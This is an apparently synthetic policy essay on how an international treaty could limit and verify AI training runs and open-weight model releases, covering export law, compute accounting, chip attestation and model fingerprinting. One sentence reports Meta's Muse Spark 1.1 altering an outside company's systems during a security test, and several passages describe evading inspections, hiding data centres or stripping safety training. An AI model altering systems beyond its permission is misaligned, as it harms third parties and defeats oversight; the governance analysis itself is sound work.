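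The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement use technical lists to coordinate exports of arms and dual-use goods. They agree on specifications, such as the speed of a chip, and apply them through their own laws. The arrangement's general note on software exempts anything "in the public domain", meaning software that people may pass on without restriction. The exemption protects research and avoids pointless controls on what anyone can already get. An open-weight treaty would need the opposite rule, because the exemption removes software from control once it is published.

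Wassenaar's members have also had trouble defining dangerous software. In 2013 they added controls on tools for "intrusion software", which breaks into computers. Security researchers complained that the wording would cover their own work on finding and reporting flaws, and the members exempted that work in 2017. An AI treaty that used a vague term such as "offensive cyber capability" could also cover defensive work.

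### How existing law treats open models

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, protect them against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

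Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, although their developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk. The EU therefore permits large open-weight releases but imposes duties on them, so its law is closest to a notice rule. Özcan and colleagues add that the EU's voluntary code of practice focuses on safeguards before release because developers can hardly monitor open weights afterwards.

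The Act also partly addresses two of the hard cases, distillation and fine-tuning. Its preamble counts compute used to make synthetic training data, which could include some distillation. Commission guidelines generally treat anyone who modifies a model as the developer of a new one if the change used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less.

In January 2025 the United States adopted the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule's abstract in the Federal Register (2025) refers only to certain "closed-weight" models. Open weights were outside the rule because American export regulations do not cover published technology. National Law Review explains that a model derived from open weights was controlled only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations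 or 25% of the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher.

The threshold for closed models could also rise. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with fewer would no longer need a licence. This makes sense for export control, since there is little point in restricting a closed model when foreigners can download one trained with more computation. In a non-proliferation treaty, the same rule would be self-defeating, because every powerful release would loosen the limit for everyone else.

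The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditing office, found that the rule was still legally in effect. It remained so until the November 2026 export rule abolished it.

The American government can still act against a closed model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic (Hendrix, 2026, *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*). Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer.

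President Trump also ordered a voluntary system of government reviews for frontier models in June 2026. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies in August that open-weight models were exempt for now, but that the government was considering including them. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the government did not plan to publish the review framework. Outsiders therefore cannot judge its tests. A treaty could keep some details of biological tests secret, but states are unlikely to accept a pass mark they cannot examine.

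MacCarthy calls the exemption short-sighted. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, version 1.2. He thinks the newer model should face equally strict tests even if its weights are published, and he would ban models that fail. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, was more cautious in 2024, advising the government to collect evidence on open-weight models and keep the option of restricting future classes of them if the risks sufficiently outweighed the benefits.

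## Verifying limits on the training of large models

Anyone can see when a company publishes a model's weights, but training happens in private. If the United States and China each promised to keep their companies' training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP, each would want evidence of what the other's data centres were doing, and the best evidence would come from sites that both prefer to keep closed.

### Checking a civilian programme and checking a rival

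Panda and McKeon distinguish the IAEA's checks inside a state from arms control checks between rivals, and an AI treaty might need either kind. In arms control, the rivals choose what to limit, such as the number of missiles or the size of test explosions, and then negotiate what each side may look at. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors lived next to a missile factory in the Soviet town of Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived next to a plant in Utah. Both groups could check large vehicles leaving the sites. The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works entirely from a distance.

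Altman's proposed agency would do work like the IAEA's, and so would the agency in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, because a state that imported chips would have to show that its companies used them as declared. A limit on publishing models above a certain capability could work in a similar way, with national regulators testing each model and international inspectors checking the regulators. But a limit on training in the United States and China would be arms control, because both already have the technology and each would insist on judging the other's compliance for itself.

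The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to open their facilities to inspectors. An AI treaty could hardly exempt the leading powers in the same way, because their companies train the strongest models, both open and closed.

### How much of a training run is visible

The size of a training run largely determines how easily outsiders can detect it. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the advertised maximum of an Nvidia H100, and never stops. Suppose also that it accounts for 1.4 kilowatts of electricity, half for the chip itself and half for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs

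10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

The table gives the result for smaller runs on the same assumptions.

| Training compute | Duration | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100 days | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 100 days | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 days | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²² FLOP (a fine-tuning run) | 36 days | 8 | 11 kilowatts |

The largest run uses forty megawatts, enough to supply roughly 30,000 American homes, so it needs its own substation and a cooling system that a satellite can photograph. The fine-tuning run needs one server, which uses about as much electricity as an electric shower.

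These figures are rough. OpenAI's numbers for gpt-oss-120b imply about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, which would reduce the largest run to 18,000 chips and 25 megawatts. Newer chips also do more work for the same electricity. A developer could instead use 2,900 chips for 1,000 days, but better methods might make the model outdated before it was finished.

Seeing a data centre from outside also doesn't show what its chips are being used for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues wrote in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips. A site with 200,000 chips would draw about 280 megawatts, and a forbidden run on 29,000 of them would use only a seventh of that power. Ansari adds that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published the rate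 of false alarms.

### Four things to verify

Baker and colleagues set out what an inspector would have to establish about computing on this scale, which they define as the use of thousands of chips for several months. States and companies would first declare their large clusters of chips and what they did with them. Inspectors would then check four claims:

1. The developer did the work that it declared.
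2. That work complied with the rules.
3. The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no large undeclared clusters.

If all four are true, no large violation has occurred, unless it was assembled from several small ones. But a cheat needs to defeat only one check and will choose the weakest. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a violation at a declared site but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, a sensible cheat would build a hidden site, and the system would have only a 30% chance of catching the violation.

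Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. One would use security features inside AI chips, two would use devices attached to the chips, and the other three would rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Chip registries and inspections would support these layers.

Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 rates 20 hardware methods as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no new science), requiring research and development, or speculative. The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, so classified work may be further ahead.

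### Registries and inspections

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that following chips from the factory is easier than searching the world for secret data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, whereas new training methods let many small sites train a model together. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres in 2023.

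A registry shows who should have each chip. Ansari rates a registry as near-term and the analysis of customs records for suspicious trade routes as deployable now. But inspectors would have to find the chips sold before the registry began, some of which were smuggled. The median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, almost five times the number needed for the largest run in the table. Chips are also harder for border guards to detect than nuclear material because they give off no radiation.

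Chips could also help to confirm their location. A server sends a chip a coded challenge and measures how long the response takes to arrive. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari rates the software version of this method as near-term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method depends on a secret key stored in the chip. If somebody extracted the key, another device could respond in the chip's place.

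Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres immediately to count the chips and install cameras that show whether any leave. Ansari rates this method as deployable. Inspections would prove that the chips are where the owner says they are, but not what the chips calculated between visits. They are also labour-intensive.

Sampling reduces the labour. If a fraction p of the declared chips are doing forbidden work and inspectors check n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one case is

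1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of a country's chips are misused and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one misused chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This chance is almost the same whether the country has 100,000 chips or 10 million, which makes sampling attractive for a treaty. Inspectors who made three checks a day during a 100-day training run would have an even chance of finding the first misused chip by day 23, early enough to stop the run.

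The assumptions in this example are generous. If each check recognised forbidden work only half the time, the chance of success would fall to 78%. If only 0.1% of the chips were misused, 300 checks would succeed 26% of the time, and inspectors would need about 3,000 to reach 95% again. Sampling also cannot detect the misuse of chips missing from the list.

### Records of what chips do

Inspectors can recognise forbidden work only if they have evidence of what a chip has been calculating. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and how the chips are connected, because they need this for billing. Ansari rates such records as deployable. Software can also sort jobs by their pattern of power use and data traffic. In one set of tests, it identified AI training correctly 95% of the time across ten types of model, but nobody in those tests was trying to deceive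 it. Neither method covers companies that own their chips unless the treaty requires them to keep similar records. A customer that splits its work between several cloud companies may also look small to each one.

Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter method, compute accounting. The owner of a data centre keeps a log of everything its chips do, lets inspectors verify parts of it, and tries to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Suppose a centre with 30,000 chips accounts for 95% of its work over 100 days. The other 5% comes to 3.6 million chip-hours, or about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is far too little for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it is about what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. A small unexplained remainder at a large site can therefore hide the training of a useful model, just as measurement error at a very large plutonium plant can hide enough material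 for a bomb.

Inspectors can verify the log by repeating part of the training. The developer regularly saves the weights and records which data was used between saves. Inspectors choose an interval, repeat the training for that interval and compare the result with the saved weights. They need a computer that both sides trust not to leak the weights, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Ansari classes this kind of proof as needing research and development, because nobody has yet made it secure and efficient enough for the largest runs.

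Another approach is to make large-scale training impractical rather than detect it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. At one megabyte per second, a group could send about 150 answers of 1,000 words every second. But the 200 gigabytes of corrections for a model with 100 billion weights would take more than two days to send. Even with DiLoCo, the chips in the earlier example would work for 83 minutes and then wait more than two days for each exchange. Scher and Thiergart think this approach would need only minor changes to existing technology. Ansari is more doubtful, because newer training methods need far less communication, and considers limits built into the chips themselves speculative.

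Records of training also don't cover improvements made afterwards. A model can often solve harder problems if its operator uses more computing power for each answer, and Ansari found almost no proposals for monitoring this.

### Chips that report on themselves

In on-chip attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it has run, using a secret key that the chip's owner cannot read or change. This relies on secure boot, which lets the chip start only with approved system software. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. An inspector could use it to test a company's model without seeing the weights or showing the company the test questions. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

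On-chip attestation would give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip does, but it is far from ready for a treaty. Nvidia's H100 has some of the necessary features, though its designers meant them to protect cloud customers from one another, not to withstand a government with the chip in its own laboratory. Ansari notes that the current version does not work across many chips at once, whereas the largest training runs use thousands. Ordinary commercial attestation is rated as near-term, and attestation that could resist a hostile state as still needing research and development.

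Ansari argues that such chips need not resist every attack. The seal on an IAEA container doesn't stop a state from opening it, but it shows if it has been opened. A state with a good laboratory might alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be uneconomic, and inspectors might notice the damage. A greater danger is that someone could hide a weakness in the design before manufacture, which would affect every chip.

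Inspectors could also attach their own devices to existing chips to copy the data passing between them or measure their power use. Baker and colleagues favour this for older hardware, although nobody has yet built and tested a complete system. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

Estimates of how long the whole system would take differ. Ansari expects the most important hardware methods to take six to eight years or more. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, thinks a verification system that works at scale may take "a few years of intense effort" to build. The longer estimate seems safer for a treaty among rivals, because new chips must be developed and then put into use in most large data centres.

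### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Whistleblowers can reveal a project that appears in no registry. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes secure channels for employees to report secret work, and asylum for them and their families. It also suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

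Large projects are more likely to be exposed by a whistleblower, as the sampling formula shows. If each of 200 people involved had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With five people it would be 5%. In reality these chances are not independent, because a government can choose loyal staff, keep most of them ignorant of the purpose and threaten them all. Whistleblower programmes are ready to use, but Baker and colleagues describe their effectiveness as unclear for this reason. Ansari's taxonomy covers only hardware, so it does not include a rating for these programmes.

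Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared facilities by using satellites to photograph construction and detect heat, tracking chip purchases, intercepting messages or recruiting informants. American and Russian arms control treaties from SALT I to New START expressly allowed each side to monitor the other by its own technical means and forbade interference with that monitoring. Ansari rates coarse detection of power use as deployable now. This method is much less useful for small sites than large ones, and a suspicious building may have a lawful purpose.

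States will probably spy on one another's AI projects whether or not they sign a treaty. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that even Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a strategy of deterring rivals by threatening sabotage, depends on each side knowing what the other is building. A treaty could at least give governments an agreed way to raise suspicions and request a site visit before acting.

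### The trade-off between assurance and secrecy

Scher and Thiergart observe that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If chips can't yet report reliably on their own activity, an inspector can read the code on site, although that inspector may work for a rival.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because a state will accept a limit only if it can see enough to know that its rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it in a future war. An agreement is possible only when the access needed to detect cheating is no more than a state can give without endangering itself.

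*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this theory to AI. It borrows a comparison between missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to tell apart from civilian buildings, and biotechnology, where the same tank can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon. A large AI cluster is easy to locate, like a silo, but it can switch between commercial and military work, like the tank. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast the country can gather computing power, where its shortages are and how its best company trains models.

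Daley's main claim, published in August 2026, is that these problems make one another worse. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see. This gives the other side more doubt, which the treaty's opponents there use to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks increase the fear of espionage. Better analysis does not necessarily help, because software that can find a forbidden training run in a set of records can also extract secrets from them, even if the state handed them over years earlier. In the inequality, better analysis lowers A but may also lower S.

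Daley illustrates the politics of verification with a dispute from early 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but the instruments of the time could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the United States wanted seven. If, hypothetically, 50 tremors a year had been impossible to explain, three random inspections would have covered 6% of them and seven would have covered 14%. Inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious cases, but neither number would have given certainty. Daley says that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable.

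The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. Later that year they signed a ban that left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive checks. An AI treaty could similarly end up limiting only the largest data centres.

One technical answer to this problem is for rivals to check each other without seeing each other's secrets. An article in Lawfare explains that cryptographic methods let one side run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is genuine. If the inspector receives only a pass or a fail, they learn very little else. Baker and colleagues rely on the same idea throughout their proposal.

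Daley accepts that such methods can limit what a single answer reveals. But he argues that many answers over time might still show how often a company runs experiments, and that it is unproven that monitoring can keep secrets from a determined state. His own vicious circle is also unproven, since he describes how it could work but doesn't measure its strength. Both claims need tests on real clusters, and he suggests that the two countries start testing before their negotiating positions harden. The Group of Scientific Experts, which developed the monitoring methods later adopted for the test ban, spent two decades on this kind of work, much longer than AI policymakers can wait.

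Joint tests can be quicker once governments want them. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site, and in 1990 both governments ratified the treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests. Panda and McKeon conclude from the nuclear record that politics has held back verification more than technology has.

### How much doubt is acceptable

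Supporters of an AI treaty can reply that nuclear verification has never given certainty either. The IAEA accepts a risk of missing a small diversion of nuclear material, and it still has not finished evaluating possible undeclared activities in dozens of states. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with some preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties could become no harder than those nuclear inspectors have managed.

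This is a fair answer to demands for perfect verification, but Baker wrote in 2023 about AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. Since then, developers have trained models on chips spread across continents, and better methods have cut the compute needed for a given ability. Most of the preparations have also yet to be made. The comparison therefore supports a treaty on the largest training runs much better than one on smaller models.

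Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and calls this a political choice. It describes agreements without enforcement as especially fragile. The figure covers agreements of every kind, so it does not show that a great power would give up something as valuable as its best AI models without verification.

Panda and McKeon offer a more practical standard, under which verification that leaves some doubt can still be worthwhile if it stops each side from assuming the other is cheating and then racing to match a project that doesn't exist. Uncertainty about a rival's abilities encourages governments to plan for the worst.

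Daley adds that inspectors must discover a forbidden run before somebody has finished the model and copied it, because after that they can provide information but no warning. His example is a modest agreement under which the United States and China would each declare every run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it, but could still train whatever they liked. This should be easier to accept than a cap, although a country that expects a lasting advantage from a secret lead would have no reason to give warning.

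Permanent auditors inside AI companies could give earlier warning of violations than occasional visits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes full-time auditors at the companies most able to break the rules. An auditor who reads research plans and talks to engineers every day can learn why a company is running a job, which a power meter cannot show, and might also notice a team the company has not disclosed.

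American companies would accept American auditors more readily than Chinese ones, but Beijing would have little reason to trust the American auditors' reports. National auditors are therefore better suited to a system like the IAEA's, where an international body checks their work, than to an agreement between rivals. Ansari also cites a framework whose highest level of assurance combines surprise inspections with continuous monitoring designed to catch deliberate deception. Its creators do not think anyone can do this yet.

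### Limits on research

A limit on training compute grows weaker as training methods improve, so some advocates want to limit research as well. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability. His June 2026 paper lists 28 possible methods governments could use to tell whether anyone was breaking a ban on research, but does not specify which research to ban.

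Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its former level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in the same proportion, which is another guess, the effect on a training limit would be large. At g = 3, meaning that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a tenfold fall takes about 2.1 years, but it would take about 21 years if progress were a tenth as fast.

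But much of this research doesn't need a large site that inspectors could visit. Scher cites a study of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had created about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. On the assumptions used above, a single eight-chip server could do that many calculations in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such server in the world.

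Some research is harder to hide. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some important methods bring their full benefit only at large scale. A secret group would eventually need many more chips to find out which of its ideas were useful. If it used a declared data centre, inspectors could compare its training code with known methods and investigate anything new. They could not do this at a secret site, which is why Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest part of the problem.

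People are easier to monitor, at least for now. Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI. Inspectors could interview them, ask several employees of each company to sign statements that no forbidden work is taking place there, or seek an international search warrant. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows its members to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so. This power may still deter some violations, though its disuse suggests that governments hesitate to accuse one another.

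This advantage may not last, because AI systems are taking over more of the research. A secret project could run many copies of an AI system in place of employees, who need salaries and might talk to a journalist. However, inspectors could read everything an AI system writes on a monitored chip, which would raise fewer legal and moral objections than reading an employee's messages. Scher thinks software should do most of this reading and report only suspected violations, which would also protect trade secrets. The software would have to be hard to deceive, and inspectors would need proof that it had examined all the work.

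Checking research would affect open-source AI more than checking large training runs would. Inspectors can monitor a run of 10²⁶ FLOP without reviewing what students publish. But Scher's methods include official reviews of research plans before work begins and of results before publication. He compares the review of results with the American law that makes nuclear weapon designs secret from the moment of their creation, and acknowledges that researchers who share work in public code repositories would have to change their habits. The rules would apply to organisations and individuals likely to do forbidden research, but much of what they now publish goes into the libraries and papers that everyone else uses.

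## Verifying limits on models already published

Inspectors can examine a data centre only if its owner lets them in, whereas the developer of an open-weight model gives the model to everyone. A treaty on published models would require inspectors to answer three questions, and openness doesn't help equally with all of them:

- Has anyone published a forbidden model?
- Does a published model meet the agreed standard?
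- Who holds a copy or is running one?

### Publication as public evidence

Developers who publish a model usually want people to find it, so they can hardly hide a breach. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released it on 27 July. Nuclear inspectors rarely start with such public information, as Iraq's hidden programme showed.

In The Wire China in June 2026, the policy researcher Kristy Loke and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argue that open-weight models are a promising subject for cooperation between the United States and China, because researchers in either country can download the other's models and check them against a common standard without trusting its companies or entering their laboratories. CAISI, a US government center, has already tested DeepSeek's models, and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has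 examined 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. Loke and Casper would begin with a technical working group rather than a treaty.

Public testing also avoids much of the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Daley describes, because the developer has already given up whatever secrets the weights contain. But inspectors can't check everything a treaty might limit from the published file. They can count the model's weights, but they can't work out how many tokens it was trained on. Training compute in FLOP is usually estimated as six times the number of weights used for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. By that estimate, a model that uses 37 billion weights per token passes 10²⁵ FLOP at about 45 trillion tokens, and an inspector with only the file could not tell whether the developer had used 40 trillion or 50 trillion. Public testing therefore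 suits a capability limit on publishing better than a compute limit.

Some releases are also less public than Moonshot's. Loke and Casper concede that open-weight models spread through "often unmonitorable channels". A file shared in a private group reaches fewer people than one on Hugging Face, but a criminal gang needs only one copy to use the model.

### What public tests can miss

A model may be able to do more than a test reveals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a technical review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), explains why testers have to try altering a model as well as questioning it. A small amount of fine-tuning, or more computing time for each answer, can make a model much more capable than advertised. A model that knows little about biological threats may still answer questions about them if the user supplies a textbook.

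Developers rarely report testing their models against deliberate tampering. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025 and found such tests for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, add that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra testing, while DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable results. Foreign testers could run the missing tests, but only after a model is released.

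Once a model is published, other people have copies that nobody can recall, so a treaty would also need to require notice before release. The 11 days between Moonshot's announcement and release would leave little time for difficult tests. Publication gives testers access to the weights, but until then they are a company secret, and a Chinese developer may not want to give them to American testers.

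One compromise would let each country test its own companies' models before release and let everyone else repeat the tests afterwards. A government that approved a dangerous model could not undo the damage, but other states would soon have evidence against that government. This arrangement would deter false reports better than a promise nobody could check.

### Tracing where a model came from

If somebody publishes a forbidden model under a new name, inspectors need to know whose model it is. They might also want to know whether a permitted model was derived from a forbidden one.

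Sometimes the developer leaves an obvious clue. Rakuten (2026), a Japanese internet company, announced Rakuten AI 3.0, a model supported by a government programme, on 17 March. It credited "the open source community" without naming DeepSeek. According to Coinlive, users then found the label "deepseek_v3" in the model's configuration file, which tells software how to load the weights. Rakuten also lists the same size as DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are used for each token. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* also cites the configuration files as the evidence that Rakuten built its model on DeepSeek's.

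But a configuration file is easy to edit, and a developer could copy DeepSeek's design but train new weights from scratch. The weights are stronger evidence. In June 2026 Nex-AGI, an AI developer, accused Rio de Janeiro's municipal IT company of presenting a blend of existing models as its own work. Nex-AGI said each weight in Rio 3.5 was about 60% of the corresponding weight in Nex-AGI's model, Nex-N2-Pro, plus 40% of the one in Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

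Anyone with the three files can check such a claim. If a weight is 0.50 in Nex-N2-Pro and 0.40 in Qwen3.5, the blend should give

0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.46

The same proportions held across hundreds of billions of weights, which is too many for coincidence. The Rio company changed the model's page, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, to acknowledge both sources. It also said it had distilled the blend from a stronger model but uploaded the wrong version. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) allows that this may be true, but notes that outsiders can judge only what the company published. Another user's copy, Hugging Face's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, still carried the old description.

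Most cases are harder, because fine-tuning changes weights in less regular ways. Developers can add a watermark, a hidden mark that helps identify the model, before release. Casper and colleagues warn that common modifications can make watermarks undetectable, and a developer that intends to break the treaty would not add one. Fingerprinting instead looks for features that a model acquires in ordinary training. As *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) explains, it needs no mark added beforehand, so it also works on models already published.

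Some methods can test whether one model derives from another using only the model's answers. *Stemma* (2026) uses fine details of how a model chooses between possible outputs, which derived models often inherit and independently trained models seldom share. An inspector could use such a method on a company's online service without receiving the model's weights. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested another method on five base models and about 700 altered versions, and detected most of the descendants with almost no false matches.

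Closely related models are harder to tell apart. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared 32 open-weight models, including five that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Its method ranked the correct starting model first or second in all five cases, but first only once (average rank 1.8). The method was used to identify the model DeepSeek had started from, not R1, whose answers supplied the new skill. Enforcing a treaty on distillation would require tracing both.

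Wu and colleagues also found that models trained separately on identical data had an average similarity of 0.48, against 0.39 for models fine-tuned from the same base. Correcting for vocabulary made the two averages almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.33. High similarity may therefore reflect shared training data rather than shared descent, and an inspector who confused the two could accuse an innocent developer.

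A guilty developer can also try to destroy the evidence. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to identify models by the internal pattern they use to refuse harmful requests. In tests on 76 derived models, this pattern survived fine-tuning, compression and merging, but it was vulnerable to attacks that remove safety training, which someone preparing a model for crime would probably do anyway.

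*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises many existing provenance methods for using rules of thumb without statistical guarantees. Those guarantees matter when inspectors search a whole website. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, so a false-match rate of even 0.1% would wrongly flag about 2,000 of them. Inspectors can use fingerprints to decide where to look, but before accusing a state they should also compare the weights and examine the developer's records.

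### Who holds or runs a copy

Running a model takes far less equipment than training it. The memory needed for the weights, in bytes, is

number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 1.05 trillion weights at four bits each needs 525 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the text the model is processing. Hugging Face's *RakutenAI 3.0 NVFP4* describes a four-bit copy of the Rakuten model that ran on eight 80-gigabyte H100s. At eight bits per weight, the Rakuten model would need 671 gigabytes and would not fit.

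With more compression, models can run on even smaller machines, usually with some loss of quality. According to Hugging Face's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, one user compressed the 397-billion-weight Rio model to a little over two bits per weight. The compressed model takes up roughly 115 gigabytes, which fits on a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory.

The table compares these cases with the largest training run considered earlier. The power figures are approximate, again based on an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per advanced chip.

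| Task | Memory for weights | Equipment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 8 billion weights at 4 bits | 4 gigabytes | A laptop | Under 0.1 kilowatts |
| Run 397 billion weights at just over 2 bits | About 115 gigabytes | A desktop with a lot of memory | A few hundred watts |
| Run 1.05 trillion weights at 4 bits | 525 gigabytes | One server with 8 chips | 11 kilowatts |
| Train with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | Not comparable | 29,000 chips | 40 megawatts |

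The training run uses about 3,600 times as much power as the server, which fits in an ordinary office with suitable wiring and cooling. Running Kimi K3 on the 64 chips that Mozilla suggests would use about 90 kilowatts, still too little to stand out among commercial buildings.

Storing a copy of a model without running it uses almost no power. Nuclear inspectors can look for traces of uranium on a surface, but a copied file leaves no such traces. The sampling formula that works well for declared chips is also impractical here. If one computer in a million held a forbidden model, inspectors would have to search about three million at random for a 95% chance of finding one. They would be searching private property, and an owner could encrypt the file, or delete it and download it again later.

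### Making chips report what they run

Inspectors cannot visit every computer, so some researchers would build compliance checks into the chips. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, would allow wide distribution of weights but place controls on the hardware that runs them. He argues that restricting access without providing a supervised alternative pushes users towards less visible channels and makes poorer countries more dependent on foreign cloud companies.

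His main example is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a tamper-proof case holds an AI chip and a small processor that monitors the chip and can enforce rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls these modules conceptual. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends adapting existing processors where possible, but lists basic work on security and verification as still to be done. The extra circuits can be small. Ansari describes one proposed security block with about 40,000 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

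Gomes suggests starting with three rules. Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set size. The most capable models would be tied to approved machines so nobody could run extra copies. Chips would also have to check in regularly with an authority or lose some of their functions. Machines without an internet connection could use licences that an official renews in person.

Tying models to machines is the part most relevant to possession, but it conflicts with open weights. Anyone can copy and run open weights, so a developer whose model runs only on approved hardware has not published the weights in the usual sense, as Casper and colleagues observe about such locks. The technical evidence is also thin. Gomes cites a system that moves protected programs between devices in 0.7 seconds, but that figure applies to programs with up to 16 kilobytes of stored data. A 525-gigabyte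 model is about 33 million times larger.

Recognising a forbidden model is difficult too. A chip can sign a hash, a short number calculated from a file, but changing a single weight produces a different hash, so a list of banned hashes would miss any altered copy. A list of approved hashes would catch them, but every student and company would need permission for each new version of a model. Chips could run fingerprint tests instead, though the researchers above tested their fingerprints on files and answers, not inside a locked processor.

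Gomes accepts that older chips would remain uncontrolled for years, and compares this with the gradual replacement of ozone-destroying chemicals. The comparison fits training new frontier models better than running published ones. Training needs ever more chips, while a published model can run on old chips for as long as they work. The scheme would also have to cover ordinary laptops and desktops, which can run the smaller models.

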